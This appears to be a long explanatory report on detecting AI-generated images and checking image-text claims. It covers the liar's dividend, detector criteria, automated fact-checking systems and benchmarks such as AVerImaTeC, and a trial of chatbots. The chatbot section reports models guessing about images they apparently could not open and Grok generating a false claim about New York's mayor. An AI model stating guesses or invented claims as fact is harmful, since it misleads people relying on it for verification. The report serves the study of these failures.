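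The picture was certainly a fake. Google's and OpenAI's checking tools both traced it to OpenAI's software, although these results may not be independent, since both tools can look for the same watermark. The account that posted it told the BBC that the picture was AI-generated. It also had visible errors, including two merged heads in the background and two figures on the left with only one pair of legs between them.

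It is much less clear whether anyone robbed such a couple. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced the story to Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the French news channel BFMTV. He said on air that he had just read police information about an attack on an 80-year-old couple at the Place de la République, but he had not seen the attack himself. The Israeli account's post placed the couple near the presidential palace, in a different part of the city. The Paris prosecutor's office said it had received no reports of an attack.

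Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) found that the image is not real and, separately, that no official reports confirm the attack. "Unconfirmed" is the right word for the attack because a lack of reports is only moderate evidence against it. Maduro's capture, by contrast, was officially confirmed.

On 21 October the French president, Emmanuel Macron, accused foreign leaders of exploiting the riots. In ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), the Associated Press quoted him saying people had seen AI-generated images of scenes "that never actually happened in France". He did not name any images or explain how he knew.

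| | The picture of the couple | Macron's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Rioters stripped and robbed this couple in Paris | AI images showed scenes that never happened in France |
| What others could check | The file, its watermark and the maker's admission | Only whether some AI images of the riots existed |
| Still unknown | Whether rioters attacked any couple like this | Which images he meant, and what evidence he had |

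Macron was right that such images existed. Besides the couple, Summers examined an AI picture of Paris in flames that was missing the River Seine. But Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, found that some of the false material was old footage unrelated to the riots rather than AI-generated.

There was also plenty of real footage of the riots. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) cites Reuters reporting on clashes and fires, and a Le Monde article about livestreamed violence and looting. Because Macron didn't identify the fakes he meant, anyone who disliked a genuine video of the riots could claim it was one of them. As Popular AI acknowledges, this doesn't show that Macron himself was dismissing real footage. The newsletter proposes that officials who call something fake should name the clip, give a method others can repeat,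 and correct themselves if they are wrong, which is much the same standard that fact checkers already follow.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that fakes give people who want to deny real evidence. A politician recorded saying something damaging can claim the recording is a deepfake, and the claim sounds more believable when people know deepfakes are common.

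*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability. It is the chance, in the audience's eyes, that a genuine recording is a fabrication. Signed provenance records change this chance. For recordings without a signature:

deniability = unsigned fakes ÷ (unsigned fakes + unsigned genuine recordings)

Suppose people believe that five of every 100 damaging recordings are fakes, and that forgers cannot sign theirs. These numbers are invented to show the effect:

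| Signed genuine recordings | Unsigned genuine recordings | Unsigned fakes | Deniability of an unsigned recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 60 | 35 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Signing protects signed recordings but makes unsigned ones easier to deny, even though the number of fakes stays the same. This could hurt people with older phones and people with good reason to keep identifying data out of their files. Alimardani and Rigot describe photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz, Iran, that showed only the ground, because anyone who raised a phone higher risked being seen. They want cameras and editing software to record provenance by default, but they also want apps such as Proofmode, which let witnesses control the identifying data attached to their evidence.

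There is good evidence that people try to exploit the liar's dividend by dismissing real footage as fake. anlen and Wojciak's *TRIED* reports that a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a real video of his own public speech as a deepfake. The accusations about the Minab graves are different because they came from opponents of the Iranian government, some of whom may have sincerely believed them. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* also found that people wrongly flagged real images as false during the same war.

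Sometimes people make a fake to discredit real pictures. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The altered picture then circulated as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated, and it kept circulating after an investigator found the original. A fake made to support a true claim can have the same effect. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, claiming that it showed the killing of protesters that January. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this helped the Iranian government dismiss the genuine evidence.

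Doubt about a video can have consequences even when nobody is lying. In January 2019 a video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, appeared after he had been out of public view for months. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) cites an account in which soldiers believed it was fake and attempted a coup, although Bongo later confirmed that it was real. His long absence had probably made people suspicious, so it is hard to tell how much fear of deepfakes contributed.

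These cases don't show how often a false denial works, or how many people would have rejected the evidence anyway. Governments called inconvenient pictures staged long before AI could generate images. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 2017 research in which fabricated news stories had little measured effect on voters, and suggests that the main harm may instead be that people feel free to disbelieve what is real. False alarms from detectors would then be especially harmful, because people could cite a detector's score to dismiss real evidence.

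### WITNESS's criteria for a useful detector

WITNESS, an organisation that supports people who use video to defend human rights, runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force that connects fact checkers with forensic experts. anlen and Wojciak drew on its cases from March 2023 to April 2025, and on interviews with the fact checkers and experts involved, to set out six criteria for judging detection tools:

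| Criterion | What a good tool does | Example from WITNESS |
|---|---|---|
| Real conditions | Copes with noisy, compressed files or warns that it can't | Detectors could not settle a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan because radio speech differs from their training data |
| Explanation | Marks the suspicious part and states the tool's limits | Fact checkers often struggle to interpret a confidence score |
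| Access | Is affordable and easy to use, even with a poor connection | One voice tool required users to know the programming language Python |
| Fairness | Works for different languages, accents and skin tones | Darker skin and heavy compression hindered the analysis of a Ghanaian politician's video |
| Durability | Gets regular updates, and leaves public use if they stop | Some fact checkers drop a tool that fails and never return to it |
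| Place in a wider check | Adds evidence to what other methods find | When tools disagreed about one image, investigators traced related accounts and established that it was authentic |

These criteria cover problems that a single accuracy figure does not show. A detector that scores 95% on a benchmark can still be useless to a reporter in Khartoum if it has never processed the local language.

Some of the criteria conflict. Detailed explanations help fact checkers but can also show forgers what to avoid, so anlen and Wojciak recommend publishing general information about a tool and keeping specific manipulation patterns private. Free access helps little if the results are poor. In Mexico, journalists ran an original photo and a deepfake of it through several public detectors and got conflicting results, with one tool flagging the original. Public detectors also wrongly flagged a video of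 Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar.

Detectors are hardest to replace when the file is the only evidence. A reverse image search can't find the source of a supposed private phone call, and no camera recorded it. In such cases, anlen and Wojciak note, fact checkers may have to use detection as their main method. Background music, overlapping voices or poor sound can still make the detection results inconclusive.

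### Several detectors and a human reviewer

Using more than one detector helps only if the checker chooses a sensible rule for combining their results. The table shows results for the same illustrative 1,000 images if two detectors each catch 90% of the fakes, flag 13.3% of the real images, and make unrelated mistakes.

| Rule | Synthetic images flagged | Real images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
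|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 135 | 113 | 54% |
| Flag if either detector does | 149 | 211 | 41% |
| Flag only if both do | 122 | 15 | 89% |

Requiring both detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms but misses about 14 more fakes. This estimate assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently, which is too generous, because compression or blur can make both misjudge the same picture. If the second detector also flagged half of the real images that the first wrongly flagged, there would be about 57 false alarms, and 68% of the flags would be right.

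NewsGuard's results allow a rough test of a majority vote, in which an image is flagged only if at least three of the five tools flag it. This rule would have flagged at most one authentic image, because Hive and Sightengine flagged none and AI or Not flagged only one. It would have caught at least 11 of the 15 heavy edits, but it would also have flagged at least nine of the 15 light edits, so a vote does not resolve disagreements about what a flag means.

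TrueMedia, the free detection service that supplied material for Deepfake-Eval-2024, now operates from Georgetown University and is testing a new version. TrueMedia's *Tools* describes a platform that combines several AI detectors and has a person check every decision a model makes. It covers images and audio, but not yet video. It checks the authenticity of media separately from the truth of text, so a user could learn that a picture is AI-generated without getting a verdict of "false" on the story beside it. TrueMedia also promises to report its error rates, uncertainty and known limits.

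Human reviewers caught one such mistake when one of the WITNESS team's detectors wrongly flagged a recording of Ghana's president before an election. Even people who sell detection software recommend using it alongside other evidence. In CJR's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025), Emmanuelle Saliba, a former journalist who joined the detection company GetReal, described its product as one "layer of confirmation" among others.

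The reviewer needs evidence beyond the picture and the score, such as an earlier copy, another view of the same place or a reply from the person who posted the picture. Journalists can trust a detector too readily when it agrees with their first impression, so it would probably help reviewers to write down their own judgement before seeing the score.

If each of the 248 flags in the original example took ten minutes to review, the newsroom would spend about 41 hours on them, including nearly 19 on real pictures. A false-positive rate of 1% would cut the total to about 24 hours, so a more accurate detector would save work even if a person checked every result.

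## Automated systems that check images and text together

Researchers have built systems that automatically collect the outside evidence a reviewer needs and then give a verdict on the claim. Most of them connect a multimodal language model to search engines. In a 2026 competition for such systems, the winner gave the right verdict with adequate evidence for about 55% of claims.

### One claim, step by step

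In August 2020 a Facebook post showed a photograph of Kamala Harris with two people. It claimed that they were her parents and that she is not a black American. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *AVERIMATEC*, use this post to show how a person would break a check into questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When did the picture appear? | It dates from 2016 |
| Were Harris's parents alive in 2016? | Her mother died in 2009 |
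| Who are the people in the picture? | Harris and two supporters, Suneil and Rohini Parulekar, at the 2016 Pratham gala |
| What is Harris's ethnic background? | She has Jamaican and Indian parents |
| Can someone with a Jamaican or Indian parent be a black American? | Yes |

The date of the picture and the date of her mother's death rule out the caption only when combined. The last two answers concern the other half of the claim, which is unrelated to the photograph. The verdict is "refuted", although the photograph is genuine.

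People wrote those questions and answers. Cao and colleagues also built a simple automated system, known as the baseline, to attempt the same work. A later version, described by Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, uses Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for every step:

1. The model receives the claim, the picture and details such as the date, and writes five questions. As examples, it also sees the human-written questions for the three most similarly worded claims in the training data.
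2. The system chooses a way to answer each question. The model can examine the picture itself, read pages that a reverse image search found, read pages that a text search found, or look for another picture that contains the answer.
3. The model reads all the questions and answers and chooses a verdict.
4. The model writes a justification based on the same answers.

The Harris photograph may show no visible sign that it dates from 2016, so the system has to find a page that published it. But when Cao and colleagues tested the original baseline with several models, the models relied too much on examining the picture, which one setup did for 30% of its questions.

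They also compared writing all the questions at once with writing each one after seeing the earlier answers. The Harris check seems to support the second approach, because there is little reason to ask whether her parents were alive in 2016 before knowing the picture's date. The models' questions were closer to the human ones when they wrote them all at once, but Gemini found 22% of the human evidence when it wrote them one at a time and 15% when it wrote them together.

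In a test that mixed the two approaches, Gemini's questions were closer to the human ones than those of Gemma, a smaller Google model, but Gemini found less evidence. It asked more questions that required a reverse image search, and the retrieved pages could not answer 62.6% of them, compared with 31.6% for Gemma.

### How AVerImaTeC scores a system

AVerImaTeC, the dataset behind this baseline, contains 1,297 real claims that combine text and images. Annotators extracted them from fact-checking articles and added enough context for each claim to make sense by itself. Other annotators then turned the reasoning in each article into questions and answers, using only web pages published before the claim. This rule keeps the fact check out of the evidence. It is slightly imperfect because about 5% of the claims had no exact date, so Cao and colleagues used the date of the fact check instead.

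A third annotator saw the questions and answers but not the article, and chose a verdict. If it differed from the earlier verdict, the evidence was probably insufficient, so the claim went back for more work. Cao and colleagues discarded claims on which the annotators still disagreed. The four possible verdicts are:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence supports the claim |
| Refuted | The text is false, the post misuses the picture, or both |
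| Not enough evidence | The evidence can neither support nor refute the claim |
| Conflicting evidence or cherry-picking | The sources disagree, or the claim is true but misleading |

The annotators also recorded how fact checkers had verified each claim. Of the 352 claims in the test set, fact checkers used reverse image search for 67.3%, written evidence for 84.7%, and analysis of the image itself for 21.3%. One check can use several methods.

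Cao and colleagues excluded claims with manipulated images when they built AVerImaTeC, so it tests whether a system can establish the facts behind a genuine picture. A system could do well on it and still accept the AI-generated image of Maduro leaving a plane as real.

The main score counts a verdict only if the system also found enough of the evidence that the annotators used:

evidence recall = reference items found ÷ all reference items

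score = claims with the right verdict and a recall of at least 0.3 ÷ all claims

The Harris check has five reference items, and a system would need to find at least two of them. If it found only one, its recall would be 0.2, and even a correct verdict of "refuted" would count as wrong. Another language model checks whether each submitted item matches a reference item. If the reference item includes a picture, the system's picture must also score at least 8 out of 10 for similarity. Irrelevant evidence does not lower recall, but each system can submit only ten items per claim.

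When Cao and colleagues gave Gemini the human evidence, it chose the right verdict for 82% of the test claims. A program that always answered "refuted" would be right almost as often, because 78.1% of the claims are refuted. Gemini did have some ability to tell claims apart, since it labelled 92% of the supported claims correctly, but it got none of the conflicting or cherry-picked ones right.

### The 2026 shared task

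A shared task is a competition in which research teams build systems for the same test. Six teams completed this one, and all beat the baseline. The table shows the top three, and its last column gives each score as a number of claims.

| Team | Main model | Evidence recall | Score | Claims counted as correct, out of 352 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.536 | 0.5455 | 192 |
| ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.463 | 0.5369 | 189 |
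| AIC CTU | GPT-5.1 | 0.325 | 0.3466 | 122 |
| Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.171 | 0.1136 | 40 |

HUMANE beat ADA-AGGR by only three claims, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. Both led the rest by much more.

The organisers gave the teams a large collection of saved web pages and images so that nobody had to pay for searches. Many of the saved pages were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices. The HUMANE team reopened these pages with an automated web browser, which increased the usable text on the test set by about a quarter (Jung, Yoon and Park, 2026, *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC*).

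For each claim, HUMANE's system finds 100 candidate passages in each of two text collections and keeps the best ten from each. It also retrieves a few images. The system then calls the model eight times. The first three calls produce separate reports on the text evidence, the pages linked to the picture, and how the text and images fit together. The next four use these reports to write 20 questions and answers, five at a time, and the last chooses the verdict and the ten most useful pairs.

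Jung and colleagues tested how much the three reports helped on the development set, a smaller set of claims used to tune systems. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reports raised the score from 0.516 to 0.554, but results varied enough between runs that the true gain is uncertain. The choice of model mattered more. HUMANE's system scored 0.634 on that set with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.532 with Qwen3-VL-32B, which a newsroom could run on its own computers.

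ADA-AGGR used questions and answers only to select images. When the team removed that step, the system ran much faster and performed almost as well. AIC CTU had the simplest design of the three. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2026) describes a system that searches the saved text, runs a reverse image search on each picture, and gives the results to GPT-5.1 in a single call. That call cost an average of $0.013 per claim, and each image search cost $0.003. At those prices, a newsroom could run the system on every viral post it notices, although someone would still have to check the results.

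### What the scores leave uncertain

The results are hard to interpret because so many of the claims are refuted. On the development set, HUMANE's verdicts were right 90.8% of the time, ignoring the evidence requirement, but always answering "refuted" would have been right 92.8% of the time.

The evidence requirement only partly solves the problem. HUMANE received credit for 57% of the refuted claims in the test set, or about 157 claims. A system that submitted HUMANE's evidence and always answered "refuted" would therefore score at least 0.44, enough for third place. Ullrich and Drchal warn that the imbalance makes the score "a problematic metric for systems used in the wild".

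HUMANE received no credit for any of the 21 claims labelled "not enough evidence", and ADA-AGGR received credit for about one. The baseline received credit for about four, perhaps because it so often failed to find an answer. Poor performance on these claims matters in breaking news, when often nobody knows yet whether a claim is true. For example, the claim that rioters had robbed an elderly couple in Paris was unconfirmed, and a system that tends to answer "refuted" would have overstated what fact checkers knew.

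The automatic evidence score is also a rough measure. Participants in the competition rated a sample of the evidence by hand, and Cao and colleagues compared these ratings with the automatic scores. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.50 between pairs of human raters. For HUMANE's evidence, the correlation between ratings and automatic scores was only 0.06. HUMANE submitted only text, which the raters often thought was sufficient, while some of the reference evidence included pictures. The human ratings still largely supported the overall ranking of the teams.

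Some of the answers may already have been in the models' training data. Only 22 test claims date from after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data end. HUMANE scored 0.727 on these and 0.533 on the older ones, so memorization is unlikely to explain its success. However, evidence about recent events may be easier to find, and 22 claims are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Dependence on search engines

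All of these systems depend on what a search engine returns. In the original baseline tests, reverse image search returned no page from before the claim date for about 13% of the images. Ullrich and Drchal found that Google Lens often returned nothing for older claims or for pictures with graphic content, both of which are common in fact checking.

The earliest copy of a viral picture is often on a social platform, but Facebook and Instagram block automated reading, so software may find the right page and be unable to open it. A human checker can log in and view it. Cao and colleagues recommend using several reverse image search engines, because one may find a picture that another misses.

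Finding evidence was easier in the competition than on the open web, because the organisers had put the pages that the human annotators used into the collection of saved pages, along with many irrelevant ones. They also used the annotators' questions and answers to choose the search terms for finding the other pages. A real system has no guarantee that the page it needs exists, or that its search terms will find it.

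### DEFAME's choice of tools

The baseline decides how to answer each question, but it goes through the process only once. DEFAME, a system by Braun, Rothermel and colleagues (2025), can go back for more evidence. It first plans which of four tools to use: web search, image search, reverse image search, and a tool that estimates which country a picture shows. It then runs them, summarises the useful results, reasons about the claim and chooses a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough information", it plans another search, up to three rounds. Finally, it writes a justification with links.

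One test claim was that a picture showed people dragging Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, into a car after a gunman shot him. GPT-4o, working without search, rejected the claim for lack of evidence. DEFAME used the same model but found reports from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera confirming that Fico was shot on 15 May 2024 and then moved to a car. DEFAME's location tool wrongly suggested Poland or the Czech Republic, but the system gave that result little weight and correctly marked the claim as supported.

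Braun and colleagues removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points on three test sets. MOCHEG contains text claims, VERITE pairs images with captions, and ClaimReview2024+ contains recent claims of both kinds.

| Change | MOCHEG | VERITE | ClaimReview2024+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every tool once instead of choosing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
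| Allow only one round | 11.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Remove reverse image search | 1.0 | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| Remove web search | 17.2 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| Remove the location tool | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Choosing tools for each claim raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, which is less than the normal variation between runs on that test set. Its main benefit was lower cost. Being able to search again helped far more, except on VERITE, where a reverse image search is often enough to reach a verdict.

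On ClaimReview2024+, which contains only claims published after GPT-4o's training cutoff, DEFAME was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o alone. DEFAME's accuracy also depends on its language model, and fell to 47.7% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. People who read the two systems' explanations found them equally coherent but thought DEFAME's evidence justified its verdicts better, so a coherent explanation doesn't show that a system has checked a claim.

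Braun and colleagues also studied 119 of DEFAME's mistakes. In some, it accepted a claim as soon as it found any picture that matched the text, even if this was not the picture in the post. In the Maduro case, a system that made this mistake could find genuine photographs of his arrival and conclude that the AI image was one of them. Some other errors came from confusing similar verdicts, such as "refuted" and "misleading", and some supposed errors were mistakes in the test set.

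### Sorting the pictures that a search finds

A reverse image search usually returns a mixture of copies, related pictures and irrelevant ones. AgentFact, a system in Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Post*, has a language model sort the results into three groups:

| Group | Definition | What it can help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | Almost identical to the picture in the post | Whether someone edited the picture, and whether it appeared earlier with a different caption |
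| Same event | The same event from another angle or at another time | Whether the caption describes the event correctly |
| Unrelated | A different subject or event | Nothing, so the system discards it |

The White House's altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong shows why the difference between near-duplicates and other images of the same event matters. The photograph that Kristi Noem posted is a near-duplicate, and comparing the two reveals the added tears. Levy Armstrong's own video of the arrest can show how she behaved, but its frames will not match the picture point by point, so a difference between them does not prove an edit. Software that mistook such footage for a near-duplicate could report tampering where there was none.

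AgentFact compares the retrieved pictures with the one in the post and checks the caption against the text of the pages where those pictures appeared. It also runs DIRE, the reconstruction-based forgery detector described earlier, and adds the result to the evidence. When Xu and colleagues removed the whole image step from an early version, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 53.4%. Removing the text search lowered it to 37.3%.

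AgentFact was tested on RW-Post, a dataset that pairs claims from the fact-checking site Snopes with the original social media posts. One claim was that a photograph showed 26 corrupt politicians shortly before their execution in China. The photograph actually showed convicted criminals at a sentencing rally in Wenzhou in 2004. AgentFact correctly rated the claim false, but its evidence was a Getty Images search page titled "3,619 Death Row Inmate Stock Photos" and a general article about China's campaign against corruption. Neither source explained what the photograph showed. AVerImaTeC's evidence requirement should catch answers like this.

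RW-Post also shows how much these models depend on evidence. With only the text of the post, GPT-4o mini labelled 7.5% of the false claims as false. When Xu and colleagues gave it the evidence from the fact check, it labelled 84.0% of them as false. That is an easier task than real fact checking, because someone who had already worked out the answer chose the evidence.

### When pictures help and when they distract

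Adding the image to that evidence did not help. GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy on RW-Post was 84.5% with the text and evidence, and 83.8% with the image added. The two smaller models that Xu and colleagues tested also did slightly worse with the image.

*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* examines this problem in more detail, using text claims from MOCHEG. The researchers gave four models the text evidence from the fact checks, then added either an image that the fact checkers had used or one that software had retrieved. The table shows the models' accuracy.

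| Model | Text evidence only | With the fact checkers' image | With a retrieved image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 62.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 49.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% |

Most of the losses from the fact checkers' images were small, but retrieved images did more harm. The averages also hide that images helped on some claims and hurt on others. On another set of claims, adding an image corrected GPT-4o's verdict in 51 cases and made a correct verdict wrong in 61. The researchers looked at all 112 images and judged 80 unnecessary because they repeated the text or were irrelevant. Many news pictures are like this, such as a portrait of the politician who made the claim.

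One claim was that, in an episode of *The Simpsons*, Mayor Quimby says from the Bahamas that he has cancelled his holiday there because of an epidemic. The text evidence was about a real mayor in Texas who had travelled to Mexico during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the claim could only be checked against a still from the cartoon, which showed what Quimby said.

The researchers then built a system in which one model writes an assessment of whether the image is needed and a second model reads it before giving the verdict. With retrieved evidence, this raised accuracy from 47.7% to 54.6%. Removing the images that the first model considered unnecessary raised it only to 49.2%, so most of the benefit came from the written assessment, which may have helped the second model interpret the evidence as well as the image.

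These results apply to written claims, where the picture is optional evidence. If a post says "this photo shows Harris with her parents", the photo is part of the claim, so the system has to examine it, though it can still ignore irrelevant pictures that turn up in a search.

### Video

To check a video, the software also has to choose frames for a reverse image search, transcribe the speech and work out which part of the recording the claim is about. DEFAME accepts only text and still images, and some of its failures happened because the evidence it needed was in a video.

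Fact-R1, a 2025 model for detecting video misinformation, relies on training rather than search tools. Its developers created FakeVV, a dataset of more than 100,000 video-text pairs. They first trained the model on examples of step-by-step reasoning, then taught it to prefer better answers to worse ones. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on automatic checks of the model's answers.

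Training of this kind can help a model detect when a caption does not fit a clip, but it cannot supply facts that are in neither the clip nor the training data, such as when someone first uploaded the footage. For example, a system would need to find an earlier copy or a news report to date the video of Venezuelans tearing down Maduro's posters.

Researchers also lack a good way to test whether a system can find out where a video came from. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* lists 14 datasets for multimodal fact checking, and VeriTaS is the only one whose claims include video. According to that list, VeriTaS does not supply evidence or a collection of pages to search, while AVerImaTeC supplies both for still images. Without reference evidence, researchers can check whether a system's verdict about a video is right, but not whether the system found the source of the footage.

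### General chatbots as image checkers

Most people who want to check a picture have no specialised system, so they ask a chatbot. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven AI models ten pictures by photojournalists from prominent agencies and asked whether each was real, who took it, and where and when. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (2025) reported that none of the seven could consistently identify where the pictures came from, although a person could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search. Later that year, RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, carried an AFP report about a protest image that had been generated with Google's Gemini. Both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot labelled it genuine.

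Those models are now out of date. Full Fact began a longer trial in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutral question about the claim. In the first five months they found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six when they asked again afterwards. Several models could make the same error, so there were more than 39 wrong answers.

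Full Fact's list describes each of the 33 errors found before publication, which makes it possible to sort them:

| Type of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Accepted a fake or edited picture or video as real | 14 |
| Gave genuine footage the wrong place, date or event | 10 |
| Mistook a video game or television drama for real footage | 2 |
| Called genuine footage AI-generated | 1 |
| Made a false statement about a document, quotation or other text | 6 |

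The fakes included a picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight from which a passenger was nearly sucked out. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all classified it as real. Grok and two Gemini models also misidentified genuine footage of a gas explosion in Russia as showing Belfast. A perfect forgery detector could have prevented the errors about AI fakes, but not the error about the explosion's location, because that footage was genuine.

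Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the trial cannot show how often chatbots are wrong. OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had used the models through a developer channel, which differs from the apps most people use. Google added that the Gemini versions were out of date.

OpenAI also objected that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures themselves. This may explain some of the stranger answers. When asked about an AI image of a supposed rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as "the East Lancs car boot sale", possibly without having seen the image. But people do paste links into chatbots, and a chatbot that cannot open one should say so instead of guessing.

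Google said that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them on the Gemini website. Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, when fact checks of many of the claims were probably already online. In Full Fact's own trial, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly after the fact check appeared. AVerImaTeC and DEFAME exclude fact-checking sites from their searches to prevent systems from copying a published answer, so Google's test is not comparable with their results.

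AI models sometimes made errors even when a fact check had been published. Gemini 3.1 Pro continued to mislabel footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. Grok withdrew a false quotation that it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then generated the false claim that he was not the mayor.

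## What happens when a forgery detector is added to an automated fact checker

AVerImaTeC leaves out manipulated pictures, and DEFAME has no forgery detector, so neither can show whether a detector would improve an automated fact checker. Sagar and colleagues tested this by running the same system with and without a detector's output. The detector's output made the verdicts worse on both test sets. Two other teams have found gains from checking the image, so the result may depend on the details of the experiment.

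### The test sets and the system

*MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 11,000 pairs of pictures and captions. Of these, 30% have false text, 10% have true text with a false picture, 30% have a picture and text that don't match, and 30% are real. One pair combines a true caption, "Scenic boats daily travel the Thames in England", with an AI image that shows the Queen's face in the river. MMFakeBench counts this pair as fake, so its labels describe the whole pair and not just the claim in the caption.

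*Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation and Beyond* (2023) builds the other set, DGM4, by swapping or altering the faces, the text, or both in news items about people. A DGM4 pair can also count as fake when its caption is true.

A language model runs the fact checker and treats the text and the picture as separate tasks. For each task it tries different sequences of tool calls, such as web searches or questions to a vision model. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends more effort on sequences that have scored well so far:

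value = λ × utility + (1 − λ) × confidence

Half of the utility score is the language model's grade for coherence. Utility is also higher for longer sequences, varied tools and steps that do not repeat the previous one. Confidence is the model's grade for how reliable the evidence is. The constant λ sets the balance between utility and confidence. A search ends when utility multiplied by confidence reaches a threshold, or when it runs out of steps.

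Two language-model agents then debate the evidence about the text and picture. One looks for reasons to reject the pair, and the other looks for reasons to accept it. An argument counts for less if it only repeats evidence already used. A third model acts as judge and labels the pair as real, fake in its text, fake in its picture, or fake in both.

In the combined version, the detector's verdict of "real" or "fake" and its confidence go into the evidence before the search begins. The debaters and the judge also receive them.

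### Results and explanation

Sagar and colleagues also scored five detectors that examine only the picture. The table gives F1 for each system.

| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRAMNet | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| BNext-M | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| NPR | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| FatFormer | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| ProDet | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Fact checker with a detector | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Fact checker without a detector | 0.81 | 0.55 |

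With a forgery detector added, the fact checker accepted more false image-text pairs and rejected more real ones. The researchers' explanation is that most false items in MMFakeBench mislead through their text or context, so the detector often labels the image real when the pair is false. The fact checker then treats that label as a reason to believe the post, even when the evidence it has found contradicts the post. In DGM4, the altered areas are often too small or subtle for the detector to pick up.

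In one example, the caption says that Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, was answering questions from opposition leaders in parliament. The picture was a face swap, but the detector classified it as real with a "probability of 1.000". A web search confirmed that Sturgeon had taken part in such a session, and the system labelled the image and caption real.

The stopping rule makes this mistake easier to make. Excluding the coherence grade, a search already has a utility of 0.76 out of 1 after using one tool once. If the model also treats the detector's result as certain, the search may end before the system has looked for the original photograph.

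### Testing the conclusion

Sagar and colleagues conclude that image-text verification depends mainly on meaning and outside evidence, and that detector output does not reliably help. The detectors' poor scores when used alone only weakly support this conclusion, because the benchmarks test whether the whole image-text pair is fake, not whether the image is forged.

Even a perfect forgery detector would do badly at that. In an earlier version of the MMFakeBench paper, Liu and colleagues break down the types of picture. AI-made pictures supporting false text make up 17.5% of all items, false pictures with true text 10%, and edited pictures that no longer match their captions 5%. So 32.5% of all items, or 46% of the fake ones, have a generated or edited picture. A perfect detector would flag all of these and nothing else:

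F1 for fake pairs = 2 × 1 × 0.46 ÷ (1 + 0.46) = 0.63

F1 for real pairs = 2 × 0.44 × 1 ÷ (0.44 + 1) = 0.62

The average is about 0.62, well below the fact checker's 0.81. The best detectors scored 0.53, while a program that called every pair fake would score 0.41.

The fall from 0.81 to 0.74 is more informative, because it comes from adding a detector to a working system. Neither test set contains a forged picture that counts as real, so a correct finding of forgery always points to the right label. The drop must come mostly from genuine pictures that the detector wrongly flagged, or from "real" results that the system treated as support for the caption. The experiment does not test forged pictures with true claims, such as the AI image of Maduro's capture, which also appear in real fact checks.

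The version without a detector could also check for forgery, because one of its tools uses a vision model to look for signs of manipulation in the picture. In one case, this tool identified inconsistent panelling and a door with no hardware in a picture of a room that had supposedly featured on a reality show. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a detector to a system that already checks for manipulation in another way.

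The experiment also does not show what a better detector would do. The detectors are old, with GRAMNet dating from 2020 and the other four from 2024. Sagar and colleagues do not say which detector they put in the combined system, or which language model ran it. However, the AI pictures in MMFakeBench are also old, from generators such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney V6, so the detectors' age may not explain much of the result.

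The system also used the detector's confidence scores without calibration, meaning nobody had checked how often the detector was right at a given score. It reported a probability of 1.000 both for the Sturgeon picture, where it was wrong, and for a manipulated picture of giraffes, where it was right. A language model that receives only the number cannot tell these cases apart.

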